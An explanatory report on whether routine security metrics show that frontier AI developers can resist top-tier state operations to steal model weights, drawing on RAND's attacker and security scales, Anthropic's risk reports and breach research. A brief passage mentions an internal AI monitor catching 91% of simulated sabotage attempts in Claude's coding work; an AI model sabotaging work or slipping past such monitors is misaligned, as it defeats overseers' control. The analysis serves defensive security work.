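# Do Routine Security Metrics Show Resistance to Top-Tier State Attackers?

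## What do routine security metrics count, and who are the top-tier state attackers?

Routine security metrics are figures that a company's security team regularly collects, such as the time it takes to install software fixes, the share of employees who fall for a fake phishing message, and the number of break-ins it knows of. Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, can use these figures to track how well they protect their systems. They most need to protect the model weights, the learned numbers inside each model. Most recorded attacks on companies come from criminals, who want money and take it wherever they find a weak defence. The most damaging theft of a frontier model's weights would probably come from a state intelligence service, which picks its target and prefers that nobody ever learns of the operation. People in AI security disagree about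 how much a company can infer about state attackers from figures that mostly reflect criminal attacks.

### Model weights and their theft

A large language model produces text by running its input through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the model's output fits an enormous body of data, and the finished weights embody most of what the developer paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting files take up several terabytes and would fit on a few ordinary hard disks.

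A thief who has the files avoids this spending and, according to RAND, needs only two more things. One is computing power to run the model; RAND put the cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The other is the architecture, the layout of the model's calculations, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up RAND study, that stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability", while stolen research ideas need computing power, data and engineers before they yield anything.

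The developer also loses control over how people use the model. It can refuse a customer who asks for help with a weapon because the request passes through its own servers, but it can't block requests to a copy on someone else's machines. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry task force on defence against state attackers, adds in the talk *Security* that a thief can remove the safety training the developer put in before release.

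Theft here means copying. The original files stay in place and the developer's service keeps running, so the company learns of the theft only if it notices the copying or if the thief or someone else later reveals it. It also cannot get the copy back. RAND identifies one clear leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and a second that arguably qualifies. Outsiders know of both because the copies appeared on the public internet. A state service that wanted a model for its own use would have no reason to post it.

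### Key risk indicators and thresholds

A key risk indicator (KRI) is a figure that an organisation tracks because a change in it should warn of a change in risk. The term comes from operational risk management, which deals with losses from failures of people, processes and systems. *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), guidance from the Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body in that field, requires the figure to have an explicit relationship to the specific risk it stands for. Customer complaints, for example, can indicate process errors because there is reason to expect the two to rise together. The guidance also lists the number of virus or phishing attacks as an indicator of the risk of IT systems failure. That pairing makes sense, but it gives no reason to treat the same count as an indicator of espionage.

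The guidance distinguishes risk indicators from control indicators, which track whether a safeguard does its job, and from performance indicators, which track whether a team meets its targets. According to the guidance, the distinction depends largely on use, since one figure can be all three to different readers. For example, patch delay, the time a company takes to install a software fix, is a performance indicator for the IT staff who install the fixes and a control indicator of the patching process for the security team. If a board uses it to gauge the chance that a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, it becomes a risk indicator for that theft, and the board needs an argument that patch delay and the chance of theft move together.

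Practitioners also distinguish between leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator points to future trouble, as a growing backlog of missing fixes does for break-ins through known flaws. A lagging indicator, such as an incident count, records what has already happened. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Good and Bad Practices for Risk* cautions that all indicators are historical data, because something must happen before it can be recorded, and that a trend may not continue where human behaviour drives the risk. This caution applies especially to an adversary who chooses when to act, since a foreign intelligence service can decide to attack a company whose figures have been steady for years.

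An escalation threshold is a preset value or condition at which a matter must go to more senior people or trigger a set response. In an invented example, a company wants critical fixes on its internet-facing machines within 14 days. It might set an amber limit at 15 days, when the head of security must find the cause and report within a week. At a red limit of 30 days, the matter would go to the chief executive and the team would take the unpatched machines offline. Thresholds are useful because the company chooses the limits and responses before anyone has a delay to excuse.

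In the worked example in O'Reilly's *Thresholds and Risk Appetite*, an extract from a risk management textbook, the target is 5, values from 4 to 6 are green, and 2, 3 and 7 are amber. Some security metrics also need a lower amber band, because a sudden fall in alerts may mean either fewer attacks or a broken sensor. *Thresholds and Risk Appetite* calls it poor practice to start from the available data instead of the level of risk the business requires. Doing so is very tempting for weight theft, because security teams have a great deal of data on criminals and very little on spies.

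### Six common metrics

The table lists six metrics that a security team might report to its executives every quarter. A commodity attack, in the fourth row, uses widely available tools against whoever is vulnerable.

| Metric | Event counted | Who causes most of the events | What a good value shows directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch delay | A fix reaches a machine some days after its release | The company's own IT staff | Known flaws do not stay open for long |
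| Phishing-test failures | An employee falls for a fake message | The company's own testers | Staff recognise the kind of message in the test |
| Share of staff with strong login | An account requires a second proof of identity besides the password | The company's own IT staff | A stolen password alone does not open those accounts |
| Alerts handled | An analyst deals with a warning from a security tool | Commodity attackers, and harmless activity that sets off false alarms | The team keeps up with what its tools flag |
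| Dwell time | Somebody discovers an intruder, some days after entry | Mostly criminals | The company was quick to find the intruders it found |
| Known incidents | The company confirms that an event compromised its systems or data | Mostly criminals, with a share of staff mistakes | The company noticed few compromises |

Three of the six metrics measure the company's own diligence and involve no attacker. Their relevance to any attacker depends on how that attacker gets in.

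Patch delay has a good link to ordinary crime. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual analysis of records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, found that exploiting software flaws is now the most common way attackers get in, accounting for 31% of breaches. It also found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists because attackers have already used them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, so a company that fully fixes such flaws in a week is well ahead of its peers.

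Patch delay leaves out the time a company is exposed to a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the maker knows of it or has a fix, because the measurement starts only when a fix is released. Such attacks are no longer rare. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of break-in investigations by Google's Mandiant unit, reports that attackers first exploited flaws a mean of about seven days before the fix was released. In the average case, a company that installed every fix within an hour would still have been open to attack for about a week.

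Companies commonly run phishing tests by email, but attackers also phish by telephone and text message. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025, while voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones the victim, rose to 11%. Verizon found that the median success rate of simulated attacks was 40% higher by voice and text message than by email, though from only 35 such campaigns. Employees who rarely fail email tests may therefore fail much more often on the telephone.

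The strong-login figure has similar gaps. Strong login usually means multifactor authentication, which asks for a code or a physical key as well as a password. This helps protect against the abuse of stolen passwords and other credentials, which is how 13% of the breaches in Verizon's data began. But criminal groups now get around it by persuading IT help desks to let them in or by stealing the digital tokens that keep a user logged in. A company's own enrolment rate also excludes its suppliers. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party firms with missing or badly secured multifactor login on their cloud accounts had fully corrected the problem.

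Alerts handled and dwell time cover only intruders who trigger an alert or are discovered another way. Speed matters against these intruders. Criminals often divide the work, with one group breaking in and another carrying out the extortion, and Kutscher puts the median time between the two at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. An alert about routine malware may be the only warning of a ransomware attack. Dwell time, the interval between an intruder's entry and discovery, had a median of 14 days across Mandiant's cases and 122 days in espionage cases. It can be measured only for discovered intrusions, so a company with no known intrusions has no dwell time to report, and the median leaves out intruders nobody finds, however long they stay.

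The last metric is the incident count, probably the figure that boards ask for most. Verizon's dataset covers more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches. An incident is any event that compromises an information asset, and a breach is an incident with confirmed, not just potential, disclosure of data to an outsider. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches, and criminals who want a ransom eventually have to contact the victim, so a large part of the record consists of attacks that the attackers had to reveal.

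An AI developer could fall under either information or professional services in these data. In the information sector, 84% of breaches had a financial motive and 16% were espionage. In professional services, the shares were 96% and 5% (a breach can have more than one motive). Among utilities, however, 71% were espionage and 36% had a financial motive. Criminals account for most recorded breaches in most industries, but espionage makes up a larger share where states want what the victim has, and AI developers may come to look more like utilities. Even then, the espionage share would include spies of every skill level and omit those nobody caught.

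### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

"State attacker" is too broad a term to test a metric against, because states run both cheap and expensive operations. RAND's 2024 study sorts operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them and by what the attacker already has in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the definitions unchanged in 2026.

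| Category | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for insiders, access to sensitive systems |
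| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the top cyber institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Each row is a rough upper bound, and the categories mark points on a continuum. The categories are cumulative, so an OC5 operation can do anything an OC1 operation can.

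In this report, "top-tier state attacker" means an attacker in RAND's OC5 category. OC5 covers operations roughly comparable to 1,000 experts working for several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion for the one operation. The experts include hackers as well as specialists in recruiting human sources and in physical entry. They can use powers that only a state has, such as legal cover and the interception of communications networks. RAND reserves the category for the handful of operations that the most capable states give the highest priority.

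OC4 and OC5 operations differ more in priority than in nationality, and the same agency can run both. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 operations are infrequent even for them. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the money, and it uses techniques that the public may not learn of for years. A company that has withstood an ordinary operation by a major intelligence service has therefore not yet faced what that service could do if stealing the weights became a national priority.

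The gap between top-tier states and organised crime is even larger. A criminal operation with ten professionals working for six months amounts to five person-years, compared with 3,000 for a state operation with 1,000 experts working for three years. The state's budget ceiling is also a thousand times higher. A syndicate needs a return on its outlay and will usually move on from a victim who costs too much to attack, but a state that has settled on one model can't switch to another victim. Kutscher sees the same divide in Mandiant's cases, where criminals seek immediate impact and espionage groups try to keep their access for as long as possible.

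Money limits such operations more than staffing does. RAND cites a statement by the then director of the FBI which implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, so 1,000 would be well under one per cent of them. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, so a billion-dollar operation, even spread over several years, would take a noticeable share of the largest budgets. North Korea's reported spending of $400 million to $800 million would not cover one such operation.

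RAND pairs the five categories with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes a system that can withstand attackers in the category of the same number, but the wording is weaker at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, and an SL3 system can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders. An SL4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions. For SL5, RAND says only that one could plausibly claim the system thwarts most top-priority operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build an SL5 system.

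RAND also lists benchmark measures for each level, and each level includes the measures of those below it. SL1 includes regular software updates, multifactor login and basic staff training. SL2 adds periodic training for everyone and drills to find careless employees. The first three of the six metrics in the table are based on these activities. The higher levels require different kinds of measures, including four independent layers of security and hardware that limits how fast data can leave the weight store at SL4, and eight layers and a completely isolated network at SL5. A company could score perfectly on patching, phishing tests and login without having any of these higher-level protections.

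The scale rests on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, who agreed far more about the weaker attackers than about the stronger ones. The categories are defined precisely enough to use, but the specialists' views on defending against OC4 and OC5 ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

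Discussions of how routine metrics apply to an OC5 attacker often conflate three questions. The causal question is whether the practices that earn good scores, such as fast patching or careful staff behavior, make a top-priority state operation less likely to succeed, and by how much. The evidential question is what a clean record proves, which depends on how likely the company would have been to detect a theft. The decision question is when to escalate, which the company has to settle in advance even if the other two stay open. Answering one question doesn't settle the others. Fast patching might make a state attacker's work harder at a company whose empty incident log proves almost nothing, and that company's executives would still need to know which events should reach them the same night.

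## Do AI companies say they can withstand state attackers?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it can't yet withstand state attackers that specifically target it. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes two tiers of protection for its models. The most capable models get the stronger tier, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which is meant to protect their weights against most attackers. ASL-3 doesn't cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks on zero-days, or sophisticated insiders. Anthropic writes that defending against such state attackers and insiders would take security investments beyond those it has made so far.

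The exclusion covers any state operation aimed specifically at Anthropic, including OC4 operations, which are much more common than OC5 ones.

The exclusion of insiders is also wider than the word "sophisticated" suggests. Anthropic applies the term to anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them, regardless of skill. Until May 2025, the company explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the version history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety commitments, called the wider exclusion dubious, arguing that a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because an outsider can hack an insider. It also guessed that Anthropic made the change because it couldn't meet the old standard.

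The argument about outsiders doesn't depend on that guess, and it applies especially to intelligence services, which recruit people as well as hack them. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights, so one compromised engineer may not be enough to get them. But RAND's SL3 covers insiders with access to sensitive systems as well as crime syndicates, so Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment is weaker than SL3 on this point.

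Anthropic lists ten notable controls, and several go well beyond fast patching and staff training. Employees' devices can run only pre-approved software. Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and sensitive operations fail when requested from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials. The company also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments. It publishes no performance figures for any of the ten controls, such as how often testers got past them.

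Anthropic does publish figures of that kind for a different risk. An AI monitor that checks Claude's coding work inside the company caught 91% of 187 simulated sabotage attempts, and Anthropic discloses what share of that work the monitor covers. There is a reasonable case for more secrecy about theft, because a published weakness would help a thief, but that secrecy means outsiders can see a list of controls and can't tell how well they work.

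### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certify

Anthropic also says it has tried to align its programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, two standards that business customers often ask about, and with ISO 42001, which covers managing AI systems.

For a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant compares a company's security controls with criteria set by the American professional body for accountants. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, usually several months to a year. For example, the accountant might check whether the company closed the accounts of a sample of departed employees on time. Much of this evidence resembles the routine metrics, except that someone outside the company has checked it.

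ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To be certified, a company must assess its risks, choose controls to address them, and show an outside auditor that it reviews and improves this process. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, and its managers may formally accept risks that remain after the controls are in place.

Neither standard requires a company to be able to stop any particular attacker. A developer could record theft by a foreign intelligence service as a risk it accepts, give its reasons, and still pass. The audits are useful evidence that the company does what it has committed to do, which matters to a customer worried about careless handling of data, but they don't test whether a state service could copy the weights.

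### Why Anthropic expects the task to get harder

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a post on the security blog rud.is (2026), found the same groups out of scope in the company's second risk report. In that report, Anthropic also extended its admission to the whole industry, saying that no frontier developer could defend against sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. Anthropic knows its own systems far better than its competitors', so its admission about itself is stronger evidence than its claim about the industry.

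Anthropic gave three reasons to expect the gap to widen. New computing capacity comes from several providers with uneven security, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defences mature, and attackers can use the models too. Finally, the company is closing the legitimate ways for outsiders to extract a model's abilities, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

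The main such route is distillation, in which a developer collects a model's outputs in bulk and trains another model on them. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI have warned that AI companies based in China are doing this to US frontier models. Distillation uses the model's outputs, so it doesn't require breaking in or taking the weights. The warning is good evidence that foreign companies want these models' capabilities, but weaker evidence about what intelligence services want. A developer that gets enough from outputs also has less reason to want the weights stolen.

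That could change if the defences against distillation improve. According to rud.is, Anthropic now has a smaller model paraphrase much of the visible text that its Fable 5 model writes between steps of a task, so that anyone trying to copy the model has less to learn from. When Anthropic trained other models on the protected transcripts, those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking ability, though the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described these defences as not yet highly robust. A company could reasonably track attempted distillation as an indicator of foreign interest in its models. A rise would be a reason to expect more attempts to steal the weights, but the count would not help predict whether they would succeed.

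### Plans for stronger security

In early April 2026, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its late-August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its Mythos model was capable enough to make the company a target for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

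This was a large effort, and some of it would hinder a state attacker. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic's post doesn't list the criteria. An outsider who knows that a team finished the required tasks still can't tell which attackers those tasks would stop.

Anthropic's promises about state attackers have weakened over time. Under an earlier version of its safety policy, it planned a further tier, ASL-4, that would protect weights from state-level adversaries. AI Lab Watch quoted the promise and said it wasn't credible without more of a plan. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, makes protection against states a recommendation for the whole industry. The recommendation applies most clearly once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.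 Each developer should then make a strong argument that nobody, including groups backed by top-tier states, has become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing weights.

Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendation unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused to meet such a standard while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This concern about competition is serious, but it does not reduce the risk of the weights being stolen.

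The recommendation also does not cover OC5. Anthropic expects that following the recommendation would require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop most standard operations by leading cyber institutions. A developer that followed it fully would still need a separate argument about top-priority operations.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It considers it plausible that its systems could automate research on the scale described in the policy as soon as early 2027, before that deadline. It also says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

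In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks, which RAND includes among its SL5 measures, would be feasible within the next one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not done comparable work on physical security, though it had added a physical security goal for its data centres.

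Anthropic's reason for these projects, preserved in its *Previous goals* (2026), was that it might "at some point in the future" become a target of the world's best-resourced attackers. A company can't observe when this happens, because a foreign intelligence service that made the weights a priority this year would have no reason to announce it.

### Other developers and the Financial Times report

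Other developers also say that protection should rise with a model's capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compared safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that all of them included a commitment to secure the weights of more dangerous models against "increasingly sophisticated adversaries". That phrase could refer to anything from a better-funded criminal gang to an OC5 operation.

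The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was more specific. It used RAND's scale and recommended security at about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, and lower levels for most other dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead listed the kinds of controls that a highly capable model needs, such as access management, layered defences and independent audits. Both documents set out what the companies intended to do, so DeepMind's recommendation of SL4 is not a claim to have reached it. Neither document contained measured results such as detection rates.

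On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that tried to place OpenAI and Anthropic on RAND's scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story, in which two people familiar with the matter said that both companies were at or just below level 3 of 5. The reviews described both as highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) instead puts both companies simply below level 3. The difference matters because a company at level 3 can probably stop a crime syndicate, while a company below it may not be able to.

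Anthropic reasonably objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. An outside assessor can't check whether the company enforces its two-person rule, or how quickly its security team would notice an unusual transfer of data, and may miss weaknesses just as easily as strengths. The anonymous sourcing is another reason for caution about the exact level.

There is little to dispute about state attackers, however, because Anthropic's own documents put them out of scope. An assessor with full access could have reached a different conclusion only by finding the company much more secure than it claims to be. It is less clear whether the two companies have reached SL3, which concerns organised crime and insiders. Anthropic also excludes insiders with access to weight-processing systems, so "just below" SL3 is at least plausible in its case.

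### What the law requires

Neither the European Union nor California requires AI developers to be able to withstand a state attacker. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it set a security goal that names the attackers their measures are intended to stop. The goal has to include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. It therefore has to include a foreign intelligence service only if the developer says it expects an attack from one.

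California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". External parties include both foreign intelligence services and amateurs with a stolen password, and the law doesn't set a level of attacker skill or funding that the protection must match. Anthropic says it addresses such legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from its own policy, so the exclusions in its risk reports don't establish how it complies with either text.

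### Green indicators and excluded attackers

Security teams usually base their indicators on their programme's goals. Suppose a developer whose programme has the same scope as Anthropic's tracks all ten controls, and every indicator is green. Every device is approved, a second employee has signed off every request for the weights, no privileged session has lasted more than an hour, and the SOC 2 accountant found no exceptions. The programme has no target for state attackers, so no indicator can show that the company has missed one. The controls may well slow a state operation, but the green indicators don't show by how much.

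Two incidents in Anthropic's August report, both described by rud.is, show that a security metric can look good even when the people involved have nothing like a state's resources. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and got a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, which would be an excellent response time. By then the contractors had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but they did not get access to the weights.

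The other incident lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the outside firms that supply human feedback on Anthropic's models used them without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models this way. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so a count of flagged requests from these firms would have been zero whatever people asked. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, it found no evidence of concerning misuse.

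Anthropic could at least discover this gap by examining its own settings and transcripts. It has much less to examine to learn whether a foreign intelligence service has a zero-day that works against its systems. A developer that excludes state attackers from its security programme could list them on a separate line in its board reports, marked "not covered", so that nobody assumes the green indicators apply to them.

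## Do good scores against common attacks carry over to state operations?

Companies with good scores on routine metrics suffer fewer ordinary breaches. Several kinds of study support this, but nearly all their evidence comes from attacks by criminals and vandals. How far the result holds for attacks by a foreign intelligence service depends on how much that service relies on the same methods of entry.

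### Forecasting breaches from the outside

Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a security incident, using only what an outsider can see of their networks. They collected 258 measurements for each organisation. Some recorded careless administration, such as mail servers that forward anyone's messages or web certificates that browsers don't trust. Others used public blacklists to track how much spam, phishing and scanning came from the organisation's network, activity that often means someone has already taken over machines there. They trained a statistical model on earlier incidents and tested it on later ones.

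At one setting, the model flagged 90% of the organisations that went on to have a reported incident and 10% of those that did not, a strong result for such crude data. The duration and frequency of bad traffic were more useful for prediction than its volume. Liu and colleagues took duration and frequency as a sign of how quickly an organisation cleans up its problems, which is close to what patch delay and dwell time are meant to measure.

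Even so, most flagged organisations had no reported incident, because victims made up less than 1% of the population. If 10 organisations in 1,000 will have an incident, the model flags nine of them and 99 of the other 990. A flagged organisation therefore has about an 8% chance of an incident, compared with about 0.1% for one without a flag. This makes a good score quite reassuring about the kinds of incident in the data.

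Those incidents came from three public collections. In the largest, which Verizon's researchers maintain, Liu and colleagues classed 368 of 656 incidents as attacks on web applications and only 16 as cyber-espionage. Another 213 lacked enough detail to classify. The two smaller collections consisted mostly of defaced websites and attempts to knock sites offline. The model could therefore have caught 90% of the victims while missing every espionage case.

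### Surveys, insurance claims and security ratings

Simple comparisons between companies can mislead. Woods and Böhme's 2021 review of cyber risk research, *SoK*, showed how basic statistics can link more security spending or more updating with more break-ins, partly because companies that attract attackers also buy more protection. When researchers account for the threat a company faces and how exposed it is, its security level does help explain how often attackers get in, especially if the study combines several indicators.

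Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, addressed a related problem of timing, since many companies improve their security only after an attack. They used an official Israeli survey to study 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government directive on cyber defence. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. The researchers then compared firms that had fully implemented the directive with firms that had not, reasoning that the first group had probably adopted its precautions before the period the survey covered.

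The relationship then reversed. The riskiest firms were large, earned high revenues and used e-commerce and cloud services. Among them, adopting six basic precautions, including up-to-date software, two-factor login and a strong password policy, cut the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%. This is good evidence that basic precautions themselves reduce attacks.

An incident in this survey was any attack the firm "had to handle" in the past 12 months, including failed attempts. The measure doesn't separate attacks by criminals from attacks by states. A firm with an undiscovered spy in its network would not have reported it, so the survey can't show whether the six precautions kept such spies out.

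Insurers have better records of actual losses. Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies, eleven of them from industry, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) and found that the two most consistent predictors of trouble were the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can try to attack, and the speed of patching. For example, the insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. The broker Marsh and the ratings firm BitSight found that patching speed predicted claims better than anything except BitSight's overall security score, which includes patching speed.

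Most of these studies show only correlations, and several come from companies with products to sell. Size also matters a great deal. In one study of web hosting firms, the number of addresses and domains a firm managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Still, patching speed repeatedly ranks near the top in data from competing firms, so its link with claims is probably real.

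A company can file an insurance claim only for a loss it has noticed. Victims of ransomware notice quickly because their systems stop working. A company whose model weights a spy has copied may never notice, and it would then appear in an insurer's data as a company whose security had worked.

The review contains one direct comparison between kinds of attack. In a study of Google accounts, login prompts on a user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks, so targeted attacks got through four times as often (24% against 6%). It is unclear how many of the targeted attackers worked for states, and an OC5 operation would presumably get through more often still. Woods and Seymour concluded that researchers should always measure effectiveness against a specific kind of threat.

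Matsukawa's *A Data-Driven View of Cyber Risk Structure* studied 2,014 enterprises that used the security firm TrendAI's products throughout 2025. Companies with similar risk scores suffered very different amounts of damage, depending on how the attacks they faced combined with their exposure. A score that works well for an average company may therefore mislead a frontier AI developer, which has something very few other companies have and states may badly want.

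### How long zero-days stay secret

Patch delay doesn't count the time before a fix exists, and an attacker may have known of the flaw for years by then. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), another RAND study, examined about 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private research group that the study doesn't identify. In her slides on the study, Ablon treats the group as a "proxy for nation-state".

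Exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years from the discovery of the flaw until it became publicly known. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only 5.7% of the flaws the group held. Once the researchers had a usable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

Because of these long lifetimes, faster patching reduces exposure to a state that already holds an exploit much less than exposure to a criminal who starts work when the fix comes out. Suppose a company cuts its patch delay from 43 days, the median in Verizon's latest data, to seven. Its exposure to the criminal through that flaw falls by 84%. If the state has held the exploit for the average 6.9 years, the company's exposure to it falls from 2,564 days to 2,528, or by 1.4%.

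The 6.9-year figure is open to dispute. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller put the average shelf life nearer one year. The seller may have meant a different kind of exploit, since the few that the research group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average. With a one-year lifetime, the faster patching in the example would cut exposure by 9%, still far less than 84%. Ablon also cautions that the results apply only to similar collections of exploits. AI tools that search for flaws may have shortened exploit lifetimes since the study.

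When the study came out, Ablon said in Dark Reading's *Stockpiling 0-Day Bugs Not So Dangerous After All, RAND Study Shows* that criminals mostly relied on known flaws and that zero-days had little value for mass-market malware. Criminals have since made more use of zero-days, but the average head start in Mandiant's data is about a week, while an intelligence service with a large stockpile may be able to hold a flaw for years.

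Ablon and Bogart add that attackers use zero-days against organisations that patch diligently and known flaws against those that don't. A state may therefore still get into an organisation with an excellent patching record by using a zero-day instead of a known flaw.

### Ways in that the metrics leave out

Software flaws are only one of the things a state can exploit. RAND lists 38 types of attack that could help someone steal model weights. Three of the six metrics described earlier relate directly to particular types, and together they cover four of the 38. Patch delay concerns flaws that already have a fix, phishing tests concern social engineering, and strong login concerns guessed and leaked passwords. The other three metrics aren't tied to any particular type.

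None of the six directly measures a company's protection against wiretaps, tampered equipment from suppliers, spies who apply for jobs or engineers who take bribes. A company may have good defences against all of these without its routine figures showing it.

RAND also asked experts to rate how feasible each type of attack was for each category of attacker, from 1 (least feasible) to 5. The score reflects the chance that a single operation could carry out the attack and get closer to the weights, even if stealing them took further steps. Eight types scored 1 for every category up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. Criminals almost never try those eight, so data on criminal attacks are of very little use for judging how well a company would resist them.

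The experts had to imagine an average technology company with SL1 protections as the victim. A high score for a state attacker therefore reflects what that attacker can do to a company that already takes basic precautions, so better figures for those same precautions are weak evidence that a company could resist the attacker.

The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed especially about two advanced methods: side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from indirect signals such as a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and bulk access to zero-days. RAND thinks such estimates may be too low. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

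Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied the scale to research secrets. At the two lowest security levels, a company mostly extends ordinary business controls. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive staff vetting and travel limits, so a company can't reach that level just by improving already good phishing results.

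### Averages and targets

An overall success rate can also hide failures against state attackers. If a company faces 10,000 attacks in a year, five of them from states, and stops 99.9% of the ordinary attacks but none of the state ones, its overall success rate is 99.85%. If it had also stopped all five state attacks, the rate would have been 99.90%. Someone reading a quarterly report would probably miss that difference, even though it is the difference between stopping every state attack and stopping none.

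The five state attackers may also behave differently from the rest. A state that wants one developer's weights can spend months learning which machines the developer monitors most, then look for a supplier, an old server or an employee that the developer monitors less. If the developer concentrates on the routes it measures, the attacker has even more reason to choose a different one.

Staff can also improve a figure without improving protection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A team under pressure to reduce patch delay might exempt the machines that are hardest to fix, or drop them from the inventory. Testers can make fake phishing messages easier to recognise. Analysts can clear a backlog of alerts by examining each one less carefully.

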